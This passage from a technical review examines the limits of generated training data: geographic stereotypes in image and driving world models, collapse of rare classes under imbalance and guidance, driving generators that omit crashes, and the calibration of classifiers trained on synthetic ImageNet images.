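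Images of some small US state capitals showed the wrong architecture. FLUX.1-schnell gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European-looking architecture, and Stable Diffusion gave Olympia, Washington, buildings in an ancient Greek style. The names apparently made the images resemble better-known places, so including a town's name in a prompt does not reliably produce local scenery.

The table shows the states closest to and furthest from the "USA" images.

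| Model | Closest to "USA" | Furthest from "USA" |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | New Jersey (331.8), Michigan (404.2), Illinois (414.1) | Hawaii (2,594.5), Alaska (2,143.4), Florida (1,988.7) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Illinois (413.7), Minnesota (796.2), New York (829.2) | Arizona (3,352.9), North Dakota (3,207.3), Hawaii (3,139.8) |

Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the generic prompt produces a metropolitan stereotype that leaves out deserts, tropical places and small towns. The distances only partly support the "metropolitan" label. For FLUX.1-schnell, the five closest capitals include Jackson and Little Rock, while California ranks 46th of the 50 states and Saint Paul, part of a large urban area, ranks 49th of the capitals.

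Hawaii would also be an unrepresentative national sample, because most American streets don't look Hawaiian. A better test of collapse would compare the "USA" images with a mixture drawn from all 50 sets of state images. If the "USA" images varied much less than the mixture, the model would be producing less variety than it can. The researchers didn't report that comparison, and acknowledge that a comparison with real photographs would be useful.

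### Measurements across the world

An earlier audit, *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023), compared real photographs of everyday objects, including cars, with images from five text-to-image systems. One of its two sets of real images was GeoDE, for which residents of six world regions photographed common objects. The study measured precision, the share of generated images that fall close to at least one real image, and coverage. Images for Africa and West Asia were less realistic and less diverse than those for Europe. A newer latent diffusion model scored worse on every measure than an older version trained on less data.

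*Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues, 2024) used a segmentation model to separate each object from its background. In the older model's images, differences between regions were 1.7 times larger for backgrounds than for objects. Background coverage in the best region, Southeast Asia, was twice that in the worst, Africa, while for objects the best region was only 1.2 times better than the worst. Images of Africa rarely had paved streets or buildings in the background. More than 90% of the cars generated for Africa were dirty and rusty, and none was a red sedan.

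When the researchers reworded the regional prompts, for example from "car in Europe" to "European car", background coverage in the worst region rose from 0.278 to 0.423. The model could evidently generate more varied backgrounds than the original prompts had produced.

The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones show similar faults. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion on ten objects in 16 countries. They generated 250 images for each combination of model, object and country, or 160,000 in total, and had a vision-language model answer questions about each image, such as what kind of road it showed. Its answers about backgrounds matched those of human annotators 85% of the time.

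Across the four models, 77% of the images of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States showed a paved one. Dense buildings stood behind 57% of the objects in images of India and 17% in images of the United Arab Emirates. Most backgrounds in every country were quiet and empty, even behind cars, so they poorly represent city traffic.

To measure variety, the researchers used a score based on entropy, H, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly:

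diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 if every image gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. Suppose a road can only be paved or unpaved. Nigeria's 77% to 23% split would score 0.71, and the American split of 85% to 15% would score 0.53. The Nigerian images would therefore count as more varied, even if most real Nigerian roads with cars on them were paved. Diversity scores can't show whether a generator draws a country accurately, and Basu and colleagues didn't compare these percentages with the actual roads in each country.

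They also applied the score to real photographs from GeoDE. Generated backgrounds averaged 0.31, compared with 0.42 for real ones, and generated objects averaged 0.44, compared with 0.60. Both generated scores were about a quarter lower, so the low background score doesn't show that the models lack variety mainly in backgrounds. Overall diversity was highest for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and lowest for the newer FLUX.1-dev. The differences were modest but consistent with Adamkiewicz and colleagues' finding that newer generators tend to make worse training data.

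### Why backgrounds matter on the road

A self-driving system has to recognise the road surface, lane markings and signs, which are background in a photograph of a car. The side of the road on which people drive also determines where oncoming traffic appears and which direction the system should check before turning.

A wrong background therefore does more damage in driving data than in a catalogue of objects. Pictures of cars on dirt tracks can still teach a classifier what a car looks like, but they contain few painted lines for training a lane detector. Object detectors may also become less accurate, since they can rely on an object's surroundings, as Roder and Schweighofer's vehicle classifier did. These effects are inferences, because none of the three worldwide audits trained a detector or examined driving footage.

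### What developers disclose about their data

The British company Wayve has given some of the clearest information about where its generators' data comes from. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Wayve trained GAIA-1 on 4,700 hours of driving, all recorded in London between 2019 and 2023. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for its successor as about 25 million two-second sequences from the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, or roughly 13,900 hours if the sequences don't overlap. The paper doesn't give the number from each country.

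GAIA-2's training data left out some areas, which were reserved for validation. This tests whether the model can generate unfamiliar streets, but not streets in unfamiliar countries, because all the recordings came from the same three countries. It is hard to find a published test of a driving generator on left-hand traffic after training only on right-hand traffic.

GAIA-2 is no longer Wayve's newest generator. James (2025) reported the release of GAIA-3 in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, and *BirdDreams* (2026), a paper on another driving generator, cites a GAIA-4. The training data for these later versions may well cover more countries than GAIA-2's.

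Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose generator from Google DeepMind. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously in major American cities, while Genie 3 was pretrained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says this pretraining lets the world model simulate events its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado. It doesn't say how many hours of video the collection contained or which countries the videos showed.

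NVIDIA has been more open about quantity, but the figure of 20,000 hours of driving footage behind Cosmos-Drive-Dreams doesn't show how many countries the footage covers. Geographic coverage matters more as the models spread, and NVIDIA presents the newer *Cosmos 3* (2026) as a general-purpose base for embodied agents, including robots.

Text-to-image models train on enormous collections of web images, yet their pictures of Africa rarely showed paved streets. Pretraining on broad video should reduce gaps in fleet data, but a model can still learn mostly a stereotype of a country that appears many times in its training data.

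### Local maps with borrowed appearance

Suppose a developer wants training data for Japan but has a generator trained on the three countries in GAIA-2's data. The developer can specify local roads quite precisely, because GAIA-2 accepts the number and type of lanes, the kind of junction, and the position, size, direction and category of each road user. Country is a separate input, and GAIA-2 learns one set of numbers for each country during training, so it has no set for Japan.

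The developer could choose the United Kingdom, where people also drive on the left. The traffic would probably keep to the correct side, but the signs and vehicles might look British. Leaving the country blank wouldn't solve this. As a rough approximation, the generator would then draw from

p(image | layout) = Σ p(c | layout) · p(image | layout, c),

where the sum runs over the countries c in the training data. A left-hand layout makes the United Kingdom by far the likeliest of the three, so most of the weight falls on British-looking images. A real generator can blend and extrapolate, so it isn't strictly limited to this sum, but it has no information about Japanese roads to extrapolate from unless some other input provides it.

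Two of GAIA-2's sample videos show how much detail a generator adds beyond its input. Given only the speed of a car starting from rest, the model generated a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. Given only the speed of a car slowing to a stop, it generated a London taxi in front. Both scenes are plausible for London.

A detailed map, like those used in Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, fixes more of the geometry but not the appearance. It can give the exact position of a lane line without showing how worn the paint is. A box can mark where a stop sign belongs without specifying the sign's shape. Japanese stop signs are downward-pointing red triangles, but a generator trained on octagonal signs may well draw an octagon in the box. The label would still be "stop sign", and a detector trained on the result would learn the wrong shape for Japan. The generator could also fill a box sized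 for a small Japanese van with a shrunken American one.

Layout checks are unlikely to catch vehicles from the wrong country. Russell and colleagues tested GAIA-2's control by measuring how well the requested boxes matched the vehicles and people in its video. A missing van would lower that score, but a van from the wrong country would not lower it if its size and position were right.

GAIA-2 also accepts text, which the researchers used to request coastal and mountainous scenes. Text may produce the right landscape, but Olympia's Greek buildings are a reason to check the details. Local video is a safer source of local appearance. Waymo can turn ordinary dashcam footage, including one example from Norway, into simulated camera and laser data for its own cars, so the appearance comes largely from the real street. But somebody must have filmed the place, and footage of an ordinary drive contains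 few of the rare objects that developers also want.

### What an unfamiliar region costs a detector

The digital-twin experiment shows how much worse a detector can perform on driving data when its training images leave out the region where it will be used. DETR3D scored about nine points lower when its real training images came from elsewhere instead of from the test region. Both training sets were real, so no generator caused this gap, but a generator that can't draw the region won't help close such a gap. Outside driving, Hall and colleagues cite earlier research that found commercial systems recognise objects better on some continents than on others.

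Results from Wayve's cars suggest that varied real data can help a driving model cope with unfamiliar cities. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that a single driving model, separate from the GAIA generators, drove in 90 cities on three continents without retraining. The company had no earlier data from about 13 of those cities (14%). However, its fleets had already collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so the model had been exposed to driving on both the left and the right. The drives were supervised, and the company gives no error or intervention rates, so readers can't tell how much worse the model did in unfamiliar cities.

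OTPP, a Canadian pension investor that backs Wayve, says the data for Wayve's driving model now spans more than 70 countries. Adding a large amount of video from a generator trained on three countries would shrink the other countries' share of the training set.

No standard test measures this effect. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, says existing benchmarks are inadequate for policymakers to judge world models in safety-critical uses. Wayve's three-country dataset would suit a direct test. Researchers could train one generator on all three countries and another without the British footage, with equal total hours. They would give both generators the same British layouts, train a detector on each set of generated video and test both detectors on real British roads. The difference in accuracy, measured separately for signs, lane markings and vehicles, would show what the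 second generator had failed to learn from layouts alone.

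## Rare classes and crashes that generators replace with common cases

Even when a generator's training data covers a country well, it contains far more examples of some objects and events than of others. When asked for a rare one, the generator may produce something more common. The evidence for objects comes from small image generators that researchers trained on deliberately unbalanced data, so its relevance to driving is inferred. For crashes, one study has measured the problem in driving generators.

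### Cars in place of trucks

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten categories. To unbalance it, researchers commonly keep all 5,000 aeroplanes and progressively fewer images of each later category, down to 50 trucks. The usual formula leaves about 3,000 cars and 83 ships. This makes ships and trucks tail classes, meaning categories with few examples in the generator's training data.

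Rangwani, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *NoisyTwins*, trained several versions of the GAN StyleGAN2 on a dataset with this 100-to-1 imbalance. StyleGAN2 takes a class label, which should determine the kind of object, and a list of random numbers, which should vary its appearance. The basic version's images within each rare class were nearly alike. *Improving GANs for Long-Tailed Data through Group Spectral Regularization* (2022) reports a similar collapse in another GAN, BigGAN.

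A second version of StyleGAN2, with an extra training term intended to help it learn from limited data, failed differently. Its sample images show cars where the researchers had asked for trucks, and aeroplanes where they had asked for ships.

If every generated truck looks the same, the labels are correct but a downstream model learns only one kind of truck. If the generator draws cars when asked for trucks, the model learns to call some cars trucks. Counting the labels would reveal neither fault, because the set would contain as many images labeled "truck" as the developer requested.

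Rangwani and colleagues traced the sameness to an early part of the network, whose output depended on the label and hardly at all on the random numbers. They added noise to the numerical code for each label, more for rarer classes, and a training term to keep the results in the correct class. On two larger unbalanced datasets, these changes improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID) by about 19% over other methods.

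Diffusion models have a similar problem. Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, found that a standard diffusion model's images of a rare class clustered around the few training images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the rarest third of the classes had about 3% of the training images. The FID for those classes was 40.1, compared with 25.6 for a model trained on the original balanced set. The balanced set also had many more images of these classes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of imbalance from that of too few examples.

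### When rare classes overlap common ones

In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) argue that imbalance causes most of the damage. They studied the network that removes noise in a diffusion model. At its narrowest layer, this network compresses each noisy image into a relatively short list of numbers, which it then expands again. They passed real images through trained networks and plotted these lists in two dimensions.

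The classes were moderately well separated after balanced training, but rare classes largely overlapped common ones after training with a 100-to-1 imbalance. The researchers think this happens because common classes dominate the updates to the network's weights, so the network draws a rare object partly with features it learned for common ones. A shortage of images did not appear to be the main cause, judging by plots for a small but balanced set.

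Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, so a better test is whether separating the classes improves the images. Rodriguez and colleagues added a term to the training loss that does this. For an image i, the term is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σ log[exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·z_s/τ)].

Here z is the compressed list after one small extra layer, scaled to length 1. The product zᵢ·z_p measures how similar two lists are. The outer sum runs over P, the other images of the same class in the training batch. The inner sum runs over all images in the batch except i, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

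Suppose a batch contains the truck image i, one other truck and one car, and τ is 0.1. If image i has a similarity of 0.5 to both, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If its similarity to the other truck rises to 0.6 and its similarity to the car falls to 0.4, the loss drops to 0.13. Training therefore makes trucks more similar to each other and less similar to cars. The term has more weight when the image contains less noise and its class is easier to recognise.

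The table compares standard training with training that includes the extra term. Recall here is the share of real images similar enough to generated ones to count as covered.

| Unbalanced training set | FID, standard | FID, extra term | Recall, standard | Recall, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 | 6.17 | 5.32 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 to 1 | 13.05 | 11.03 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
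| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | 7.70 | 5.37 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Faces grouped by hair colour | 10.28 | 8.12 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The gains are consistent but modest. They were measured across all classes combined, on images no more than 64 pixels wide. The researchers did not train a downstream model on the generated images.

Overlap between classes can also be useful. Chen and colleagues reduced the FID for rare categories from 40.1 to 30.4 with a method that does nearly the opposite in the first steps of generation. It makes those steps depend less on the class label, so that rare classes can use what the network has learned from common ones, while a second term pushes individual images apart. Part of the gain came from training on rare images more often, which alone reduced the FID to 33.6. A generator can reasonably reuse wheels, shadows and road surfaces from its many pictures of cars when it draws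 a truck, but it shouldn't reproduce the whole car.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuLT*, found that such images improved a downstream classifier. They trained a diffusion model only on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 and generated enough images to bring each class up to 500. They then filtered the generated images, added them to the real ones, and gave the generated images less weight in training. Accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 real images rose from 9.1% to 29.0%, and overall accuracy rose from 38.3% to 50.7%.

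Much of this benefit depended on training the generator on the common classes too. When Shao and colleagues left those classes out, accuracy on the rarer classes rose only from 25.0% to 26.0%. When they included the common classes, it rose to 32.8%, even though the generator still made images only for the rarer ones.

The filter also gives a rough idea of how often the generator drew the wrong thing. A classifier trained on the real images estimated the probability that each generated image belonged to the requested class. The researchers discarded images with a probability below one in two million, a lenient threshold that still removed about a quarter of the 39,153 images. The classifier was poor at rare classes and must have misjudged some images. Still, discarding the rejected images raised overall accuracy from 48.4% to 50.7%, so many of them were probably harmful.

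A stricter filter, which kept only the half of the generated images closest to real ones pixel by pixel, reduced accuracy to 47.3%, below the result with no filter. An image that closely copies an existing photograph adds little to the training data.

### How guidance narrows a class

A generator that has learned the full variety of a class may still draw only part of it, because of the guidance setting. At each step, a diffusion model with guidance makes two predictions of the noise in the current image x. One uses the class label c and the other ignores it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

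guided prediction = ε(x) + w·[ε(x, c) − ε(x)].

This is the ordinary prediction for the class when w = 1, and higher values of w strengthen the label's influence. Rodriguez and colleagues write the same rule with ω = w − 1.

The predicted noise points, up to a scale factor, in the direction in which the log-probability of the image falls fastest. Removing it therefore moves the image towards higher probability. With guidance, the quantity that the sampler tries to increase becomes

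w·log p(x|c) − (w − 1)·log p(x) = log p(x|c) + (w − 1)·log[p(x|c)/p(x)].

By Bayes' theorem, p(x|c)/p(x) equals p(c|x)/p(c). Since p(c) is the same for every image, it doesn't affect which images are favoured. The idealised target is therefore proportional to

p(x|c)·p(c|x)^(w−1).

The first factor is how often an image occurs within the class, and the second is higher for images that are easy to recognise as members of that class.

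Suppose 80% of trucks have a typical shape and 20% an atypical one, such as a truck hidden under its load. Let p(c|x), the probability that an image with a given shape shows a truck, be 0.9 for typical trucks and 0.3 for atypical ones. At w = 3, the exponent is 2, so the relative weights are

- typical: 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648
- atypical: 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018.

The atypical share falls from 20% to 0.018/0.666, or 2.7%. The table shows how quickly it shrinks in this example.

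| Guidance w | Atypical share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 7.5 | 0.02% |

Real samplers only approximate this target. They apply the rule separately at every noise level, which doesn't produce exactly the same distribution, and the network's predictions contain errors. But the calculation is consistent with Adamkiewicz and colleagues' finding that classifiers did much better when trained on images generated with a guidance setting of 2.0 instead of 7.5.

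Guidance could especially reduce the variety of a rare class that resembles a common one. If cars vastly outnumber trucks, a picture that could show either is probably a car, so p(c|x) for the truck class is low when a truck looks somewhat like a car. Strong guidance will then steer the generator away from such trucks. Developers can't simply switch guidance off, because it also keeps the generator from drawing cars when asked for trucks.

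Separating the classes during training may reduce this conflict. Rodriguez and colleagues found that their method generally worked best with less guidance than two earlier remedies did. On CIFAR-10 with a 100-to-1 imbalance, they used w = 1.6 for their method and 2.0 for the other two. In the truck example, w = 1.6 would leave the atypical share at about 11%.

### Generated drives in which the crash never happens

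Driving fleets rarely record crashes, and the dangerous encounters in their logs nearly always end safely because someone brakes or swerves in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested whether driving generators trained on such logs produce safe endings even when a crash is imminent. The researchers call this survivorship bias because the training data contain few encounters that ended in a crash.

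The researchers selected 100 dashcam videos in which the car carrying the camera crashes. They used them to test two published driving generators, Vista (2024) and GEM (2025), and a new one that they call the neutral world model. Each model received one frame from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated 25 frames, or about four seconds of video.

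The new model is based on Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. Its training set combined 7,700 ordinary clips from nuScenes with 7,939 clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 show a crash. Because the researchers repeated clips with turns, 41% of the training examples contained a crash. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the image containing other road users.

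The table shows how often each model generated a crash. The first row uses frames from half a second before a real crash, and the second uses crash-free clips from the same accident collection.

| Starting point | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds before a real crash (100 clips) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Ordinary driving, MM-AU (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Vista and GEM also generated few crashes when started earlier, up to two seconds before impact. The difference at half a second before impact is too large to be sampling error. With 100 clips, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 5% to 16% for Vista, 7% to 20% for GEM and 78% to 92% for the new model.

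The false-collision rate is less certain. The new model's 8% comes from only four clips, and its interval runs from about 3% to 19%. On 100 ordinary nuScenes clips, no model generated more than one false crash. Even a 1% rate could be a problem in routine use, where real crashes are rare. If one starting frame in 1,000 led to a crash, a model with 86% recall and a 1% false-collision rate would generate about 12 false crashes for every real one.

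The researchers sorted the missed crashes into four kinds. In the most common kind for both older models, the car carrying the camera left its assigned path, for instance by slowing down or stopping. In another common kind, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing because both moved at the same speed or the scene froze. Together, these two kinds accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. In the rest of the missed crashes, the other road user changed course or speed, or faded from view.

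In one example, a van crosses the car's path and the two collide. Vista made the van disappear, while GEM stopped the car. In a rear-end collision, Vista kept the vehicle in front at a constant distance, and GEM made it accelerate away.

Some of these errors may not come from a learned preference for safe endings. A model may leave the given path because it follows paths poorly in general, and the category for frozen scenes also includes videos that deteriorated. These errors all produce safe endings but may need different remedies. Accident videos can teach a model what a crash looks like, while poor path-following might improve with better training on ordinary drives.

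### Other reasons for the gap

The accident videos probably explain much of the new model's lead, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The researchers don't report results for the same model trained without those videos, and the new model differs from Vista and GEM in other ways, including the extra weight on road users.

The models also differed in guidance. Vista and GEM used fixed settings of 2.5 and 1.5. The new model's guidance took the difference between its prediction and that of the original Stable Video Diffusion, which received no path and no training on the accident clips, and multiplied it by a factor that rose from 1 to 9 over the clip. By the reasoning above, this should strengthen whatever the extra training and the path contributed, which could make the car follow its path more closely and crashes more frequent.

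The path may have revealed that a crash occurred. The researchers gave the models the car's position at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20, taken from the complete accident video. At about six frames per second, a crash half a second into the clip comes at frame 3, before all four positions. A model trained on thousands of crashes could learn that a sudden stop in the path usually means a collision. Vista and GEM received the same positions but would have had little chance to learn this from ordinary driving. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would have blurred abrupt stops but not necessarily hidden them.

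The new model also had an advantage because its training clips came from the same collection as the test clips, though from different videos. Its low rate of false crashes on ordinary MM-AU clips shows that it wasn't just generating a crash whenever it recognised the style of footage, but not how well it would predict crashes filmed by other cameras or in other places.

People judged whether each generated video contained a crash. They saw the videos in random order with the model names hidden, which limits bias, but a near miss and a light collision can look alike in a small, blurry clip. Each model generated only one video per starting frame, and another random sample might have ended differently. The figures are therefore a better estimate of average behaviour across scenes than of the chance of a crash in any one scene.

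Vista and GEM may not represent current driving generators. The study did not test Waymo's world model, GAIA-3 or Cosmos 3, and their developers could have trained them on more accident footage. Generators made specifically for crash videos, such as Ctrl-Crash (2025), already produce realistic ones, but according to the study, they don't take the car's planned path as input, so they can't show what would happen if the car took a particular action.

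### Choosing an action from generated video

A generator that leaves out crashes can make a dangerous action look safe. To measure this, the researchers gave Vista and the new model two possible paths for the same scene, generated a video for each and used a scoring rule to choose between them. The rule was

R = S·(5T + 5P + 2C)/12,

where T rewards keeping a safe distance, P rewards suitable progress and C rewards smooth driving. S is 1 unless software detects another road user within half a metre. If that happens t seconds into the four-second video, S becomes 0.5·t/4. At one second, for example, S is 0.125, so the path can't score more than 0.125 however smooth it is. The software looks for road users in the generated frames, so a pedestrian who fades from the video also disappears from the safety score.

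The first test used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The researchers kept only scenes in which one of two driving policies proposed a path that scored above 0.9 and the other proposed one that scored below 0.2. Each policy had the better path in half of the scenes. Using Vista to choose between the two paths gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the new model and 0.959 for always choosing the better one.

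Always using the same policy would have scored between 0.45 and 0.60, so Vista's videos helped only a little. Assuming the chosen paths had typical scores, Vista picked the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the new model in 77% to 82%. The researchers chose these scenes because the policies disagreed sharply, so the scores don't show how much either model would improve ordinary driving.

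The second test used a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six trials, with and without snow, someone pulled the dummy across the van's path while a human driver slowed to a stop. The researchers took ten frames from each trial, five from before the crossing and five from the driver's response. For each frame, the models had to choose between braking and driving on, and the driver's action counted as correct.

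| Stage | Correct action | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | Drive on | 100% | 90% |
| During the driver's response | Brake | 30% | 100% |

In one crossing, driving on scored 0.065 and braking scored 0.979 with the new model's videos. With Vista's videos, driving on scored 0.752 and braking scored 0.588, so the choice under the scoring rule was to drive on towards the dummy. In another of Vista's videos, the dummy stayed at about the same distance even though the van was supposed to be moving forward. The new model's three errors all involved braking at the last frame before the crossing began, which is a much safer mistake.

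This test avoids the problem of paths that reveal a crash, because the van never hit the dummy and the path in which it keeps driving was invented. The researchers also did not train the new model on footage from the van. But five frames from the same crossing are not independent tests, so the evidence amounts to six low-speed crossings. The model never controlled the van, and it took about 23 seconds to generate each four-second video.

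Missing crashes could make a policy tested inside a world model look safer than it is. The result is weaker evidence about detectors, because no detector was trained on the generated videos. A detector trained on them might lack views of vehicles that are very close or damaged by a collision. A policy trained on generated outcomes could be affected more directly, by learning that driving towards a crossing van usually does not cause a crash. Both training effects are inferences, and repeated training on generated data could make them worse.

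A developer can constrain the generator by specifying how other road users move. The researchers tested this with the new model in 158 nuScenes scenes, using software that plans both a collision course for a vehicle or pedestrian and a way to avoid the conflict. They compared how far the requested boxes moved sideways from the recorded path with how far the generated road users moved. For each extra 100 pixels requested, vehicles moved about 96 pixels and pedestrians about 84.

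Pedestrians therefore tended to stay closer to their original, safe path than the developer had requested. If the developer used the requested boxes as labels, some would only partly cover the pedestrian, and the error would grow with the size of the change.

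## Confidence of classifiers trained on synthetic copies of ImageNet

A downstream model will probably make mistakes on things its generator left out. The harm depends partly on the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. For example, the software that plans a car's movements can slow the car for a low-confidence detection, but it has little basis for treating a detection with 95% confidence as uncertain.

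Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's N predictions into bins by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N)·|accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence and 70% of them are right. The gap is 25 points, and so is the ECE if there are no other predictions. If the model also makes 1,000 predictions at 60% confidence and 60% are right, the ECE falls to 12.5 points, although the confident predictions are as misleading as before. ECE also ignores direction, so a model that is right 95% of the time but states 70% confidence gets the same score as one with the opposite fault.

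### Calibration with generated and real training images

In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) compared four models trained on generated images with nine trained on real ones. Two of the four were ordinary classifiers, the ResNet-50 that Sariyildiz and colleagues trained on their copy of ImageNet and a ViT-B vision transformer. SynCLR learned features from 600 million generated images without category labels, and the researchers then fitted its final layer to real ImageNet photographs. SynCLIP learned to match 371 million generated images with captions and was not trained on ImageNet.

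Singh and colleagues found these models mostly well calibrated on ImageNet and, to some extent, on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons and sketches. All the models were poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often misclassify, but those trained on real images generally did better. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion's web training data covers the first two sets well but contains few pictures like those in ImageNet-A. The paper plots these results but gives no numerical values.

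The paper's own summary lists calibration among the weaknesses of classifiers trained on synthetic images, so "mostly well calibrated" is too generous a description of the ordinary classifiers. In a separate comparison of prompts, the ViT-B trained on 16 million images generated from class names had an accuracy of 51% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 28 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 79%.

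Adding captions to the class names in the prompts lowered ECE to 16 points and raised accuracy to 60%. By the same reasoning, average confidence would have fallen only from 79% to 76%, so most of the drop in ECE came from higher accuracy.

CLIP models gave better results. The table shows their ECE in points for training sets of two sizes, and accuracy for the larger size.

| Training images | ECE, 64 million images | ECE, 371 million images | Accuracy, 371 million images |
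|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 22 | 14 | 66% |
| Generated | 25 | 16 | 55% |
| Real and generated | 16 | 11 | 66% |

Classifiers trained only on generated images were only slightly less well calibrated than those trained on real ones, and training on a mixture with the same total number of images gave better calibration than either. The mixture combined the two sources at random, so an image's source probably revealed little about its class. This avoids the shortcut in the security-label experiment, where one class contained real images and the other generated ones.

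### Unfamiliar images, backgrounds and bad weather

A classifier should also be less confident about images unlike anything in its training data. Singh and colleagues tested this with ImageNet as the familiar set and three collections of scenes, plants and animals as the unfamiliar ones. They used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated the two. AUROC is the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

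The table pairs each model with a similar one trained on real images. The background gap is how many points accuracy drops when researchers replace a background typical of the object's class with one from another class. The last column is the share of its normal accuracy that a model keeps on images with noise, blur, snow, fog or similar faults.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | AUROC | Background gap | Accuracy kept |
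|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 0.86 | 5.7 | 66.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 0.70 | 8.5 | 33.5% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8% | 0.84 | 7.9 | 69.7% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 0.74 | 5.4 | 49.8% |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2 million real | 76.7% | 0.87 | 9.5 | 70.8% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 0.88 | 6.2 | 62.0% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 0.76 | 5.9 | 66.8% |
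| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 0.72 | 5.3 | 42.6% |

The ordinary classifiers trained on generated images were much worse at detecting unfamiliar images than those trained on real ones. With the confidence cut-off set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-50 trained on generated images also accepted 86% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 60% for the ResNet-50 trained on real images. SynCLR did about as well as the models trained on real images, but its final layer was trained on real photographs, and it had 500 times as many training images as MoCo v3.

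The four models trained on generated images did not clearly rely more on backgrounds than their counterparts, and three of them had smaller gaps. The exception, ResNet-50, already had trouble with pasted objects. Its accuracy fell from 66% to 44% even when the new background suited the object.

Image faults reduced performance most consistently. In simulated fog, accuracy was 58% for the ViT-B trained on real images and 31% for the one trained on generated images. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the noise and blur that real photographs already contain and generated ones lack. This fits Nebioglu and colleagues' finding that autoencoders remove sensor noise. The weakness is a concern for driving, where cameras are often wet, dirty or shaking, although developers can add such faults to generated images.

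### Why clean examples could make a model overconfident

One possible explanation for overconfidence is that generated classes are too cleanly separated. Take a classifier that chooses between two categories. Let z be its score for the correct category minus its score for the other. Its confidence in the correct category and its training loss are

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), loss = log(1 + e^(−z)).

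If every training image is already on the correct side of the decision boundary, training can keep lowering the loss by making the scores larger. For example, increasing the score z from 3 to 6 raises confidence from 95% to 99.8% and reduces the loss from 0.049 to 0.002.

Ambiguous training images keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. Suppose ten images look alike, and seven are labeled "cyclist" and three "motorcyclist". The average loss is lowest when the classifier gives "cyclist" a probability of 70%, because higher confidence raises the loss on the three motorcyclists more than it lowers it on the seven cyclists. Without such images, training does little to limit the classifier's confidence near the boundary between classes, where many real objects lie.

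Generated data may contain few ambiguous images, because guidance favours pictures that are easy to recognise. Filters that keep only the best matches to a prompt have the same effect.

Researchers have tested parts of this explanation. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that generated images were easy to classify but poor for training. They interpret this as a sign that such images form overly separable clusters that miss the complex boundaries in real data. They didn't measure confidence, so their experiment supports the claim about separation but not the claim that separation leads to overconfidence.

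Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, tested whether ambiguous images help. They had a diffusion model start from the same random noise several times while gradually changing the requested category, for example from dog to cat. The results look like whole animals of mixed appearance, not two photographs laid over each other. The requested mixture was a poor guide to what the picture showed, so they estimated the label from the image's CLIP features. If r is the image's position on the line between the average features of the two categories, with 0 for dog and 1 for cat, then

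share of "cat" in the label = 1/(1 + e^(−s(r − 1/2))),

where s sets how sharply the label changes. With s = 10, an image at r = 0.6 is 73% cat.

Luo and colleagues report that training with these images improved calibration more than earlier methods did. The result shows that generated data can improve calibration when researchers design it for that purpose, but it doesn't prove that a lack of ambiguous images caused the overconfidence of Singh and colleagues' classifiers. *Fill In The Gaps* (2024) applies a similar idea to text, generating examples for the confidence ranges where a model's confidence and accuracy differ.

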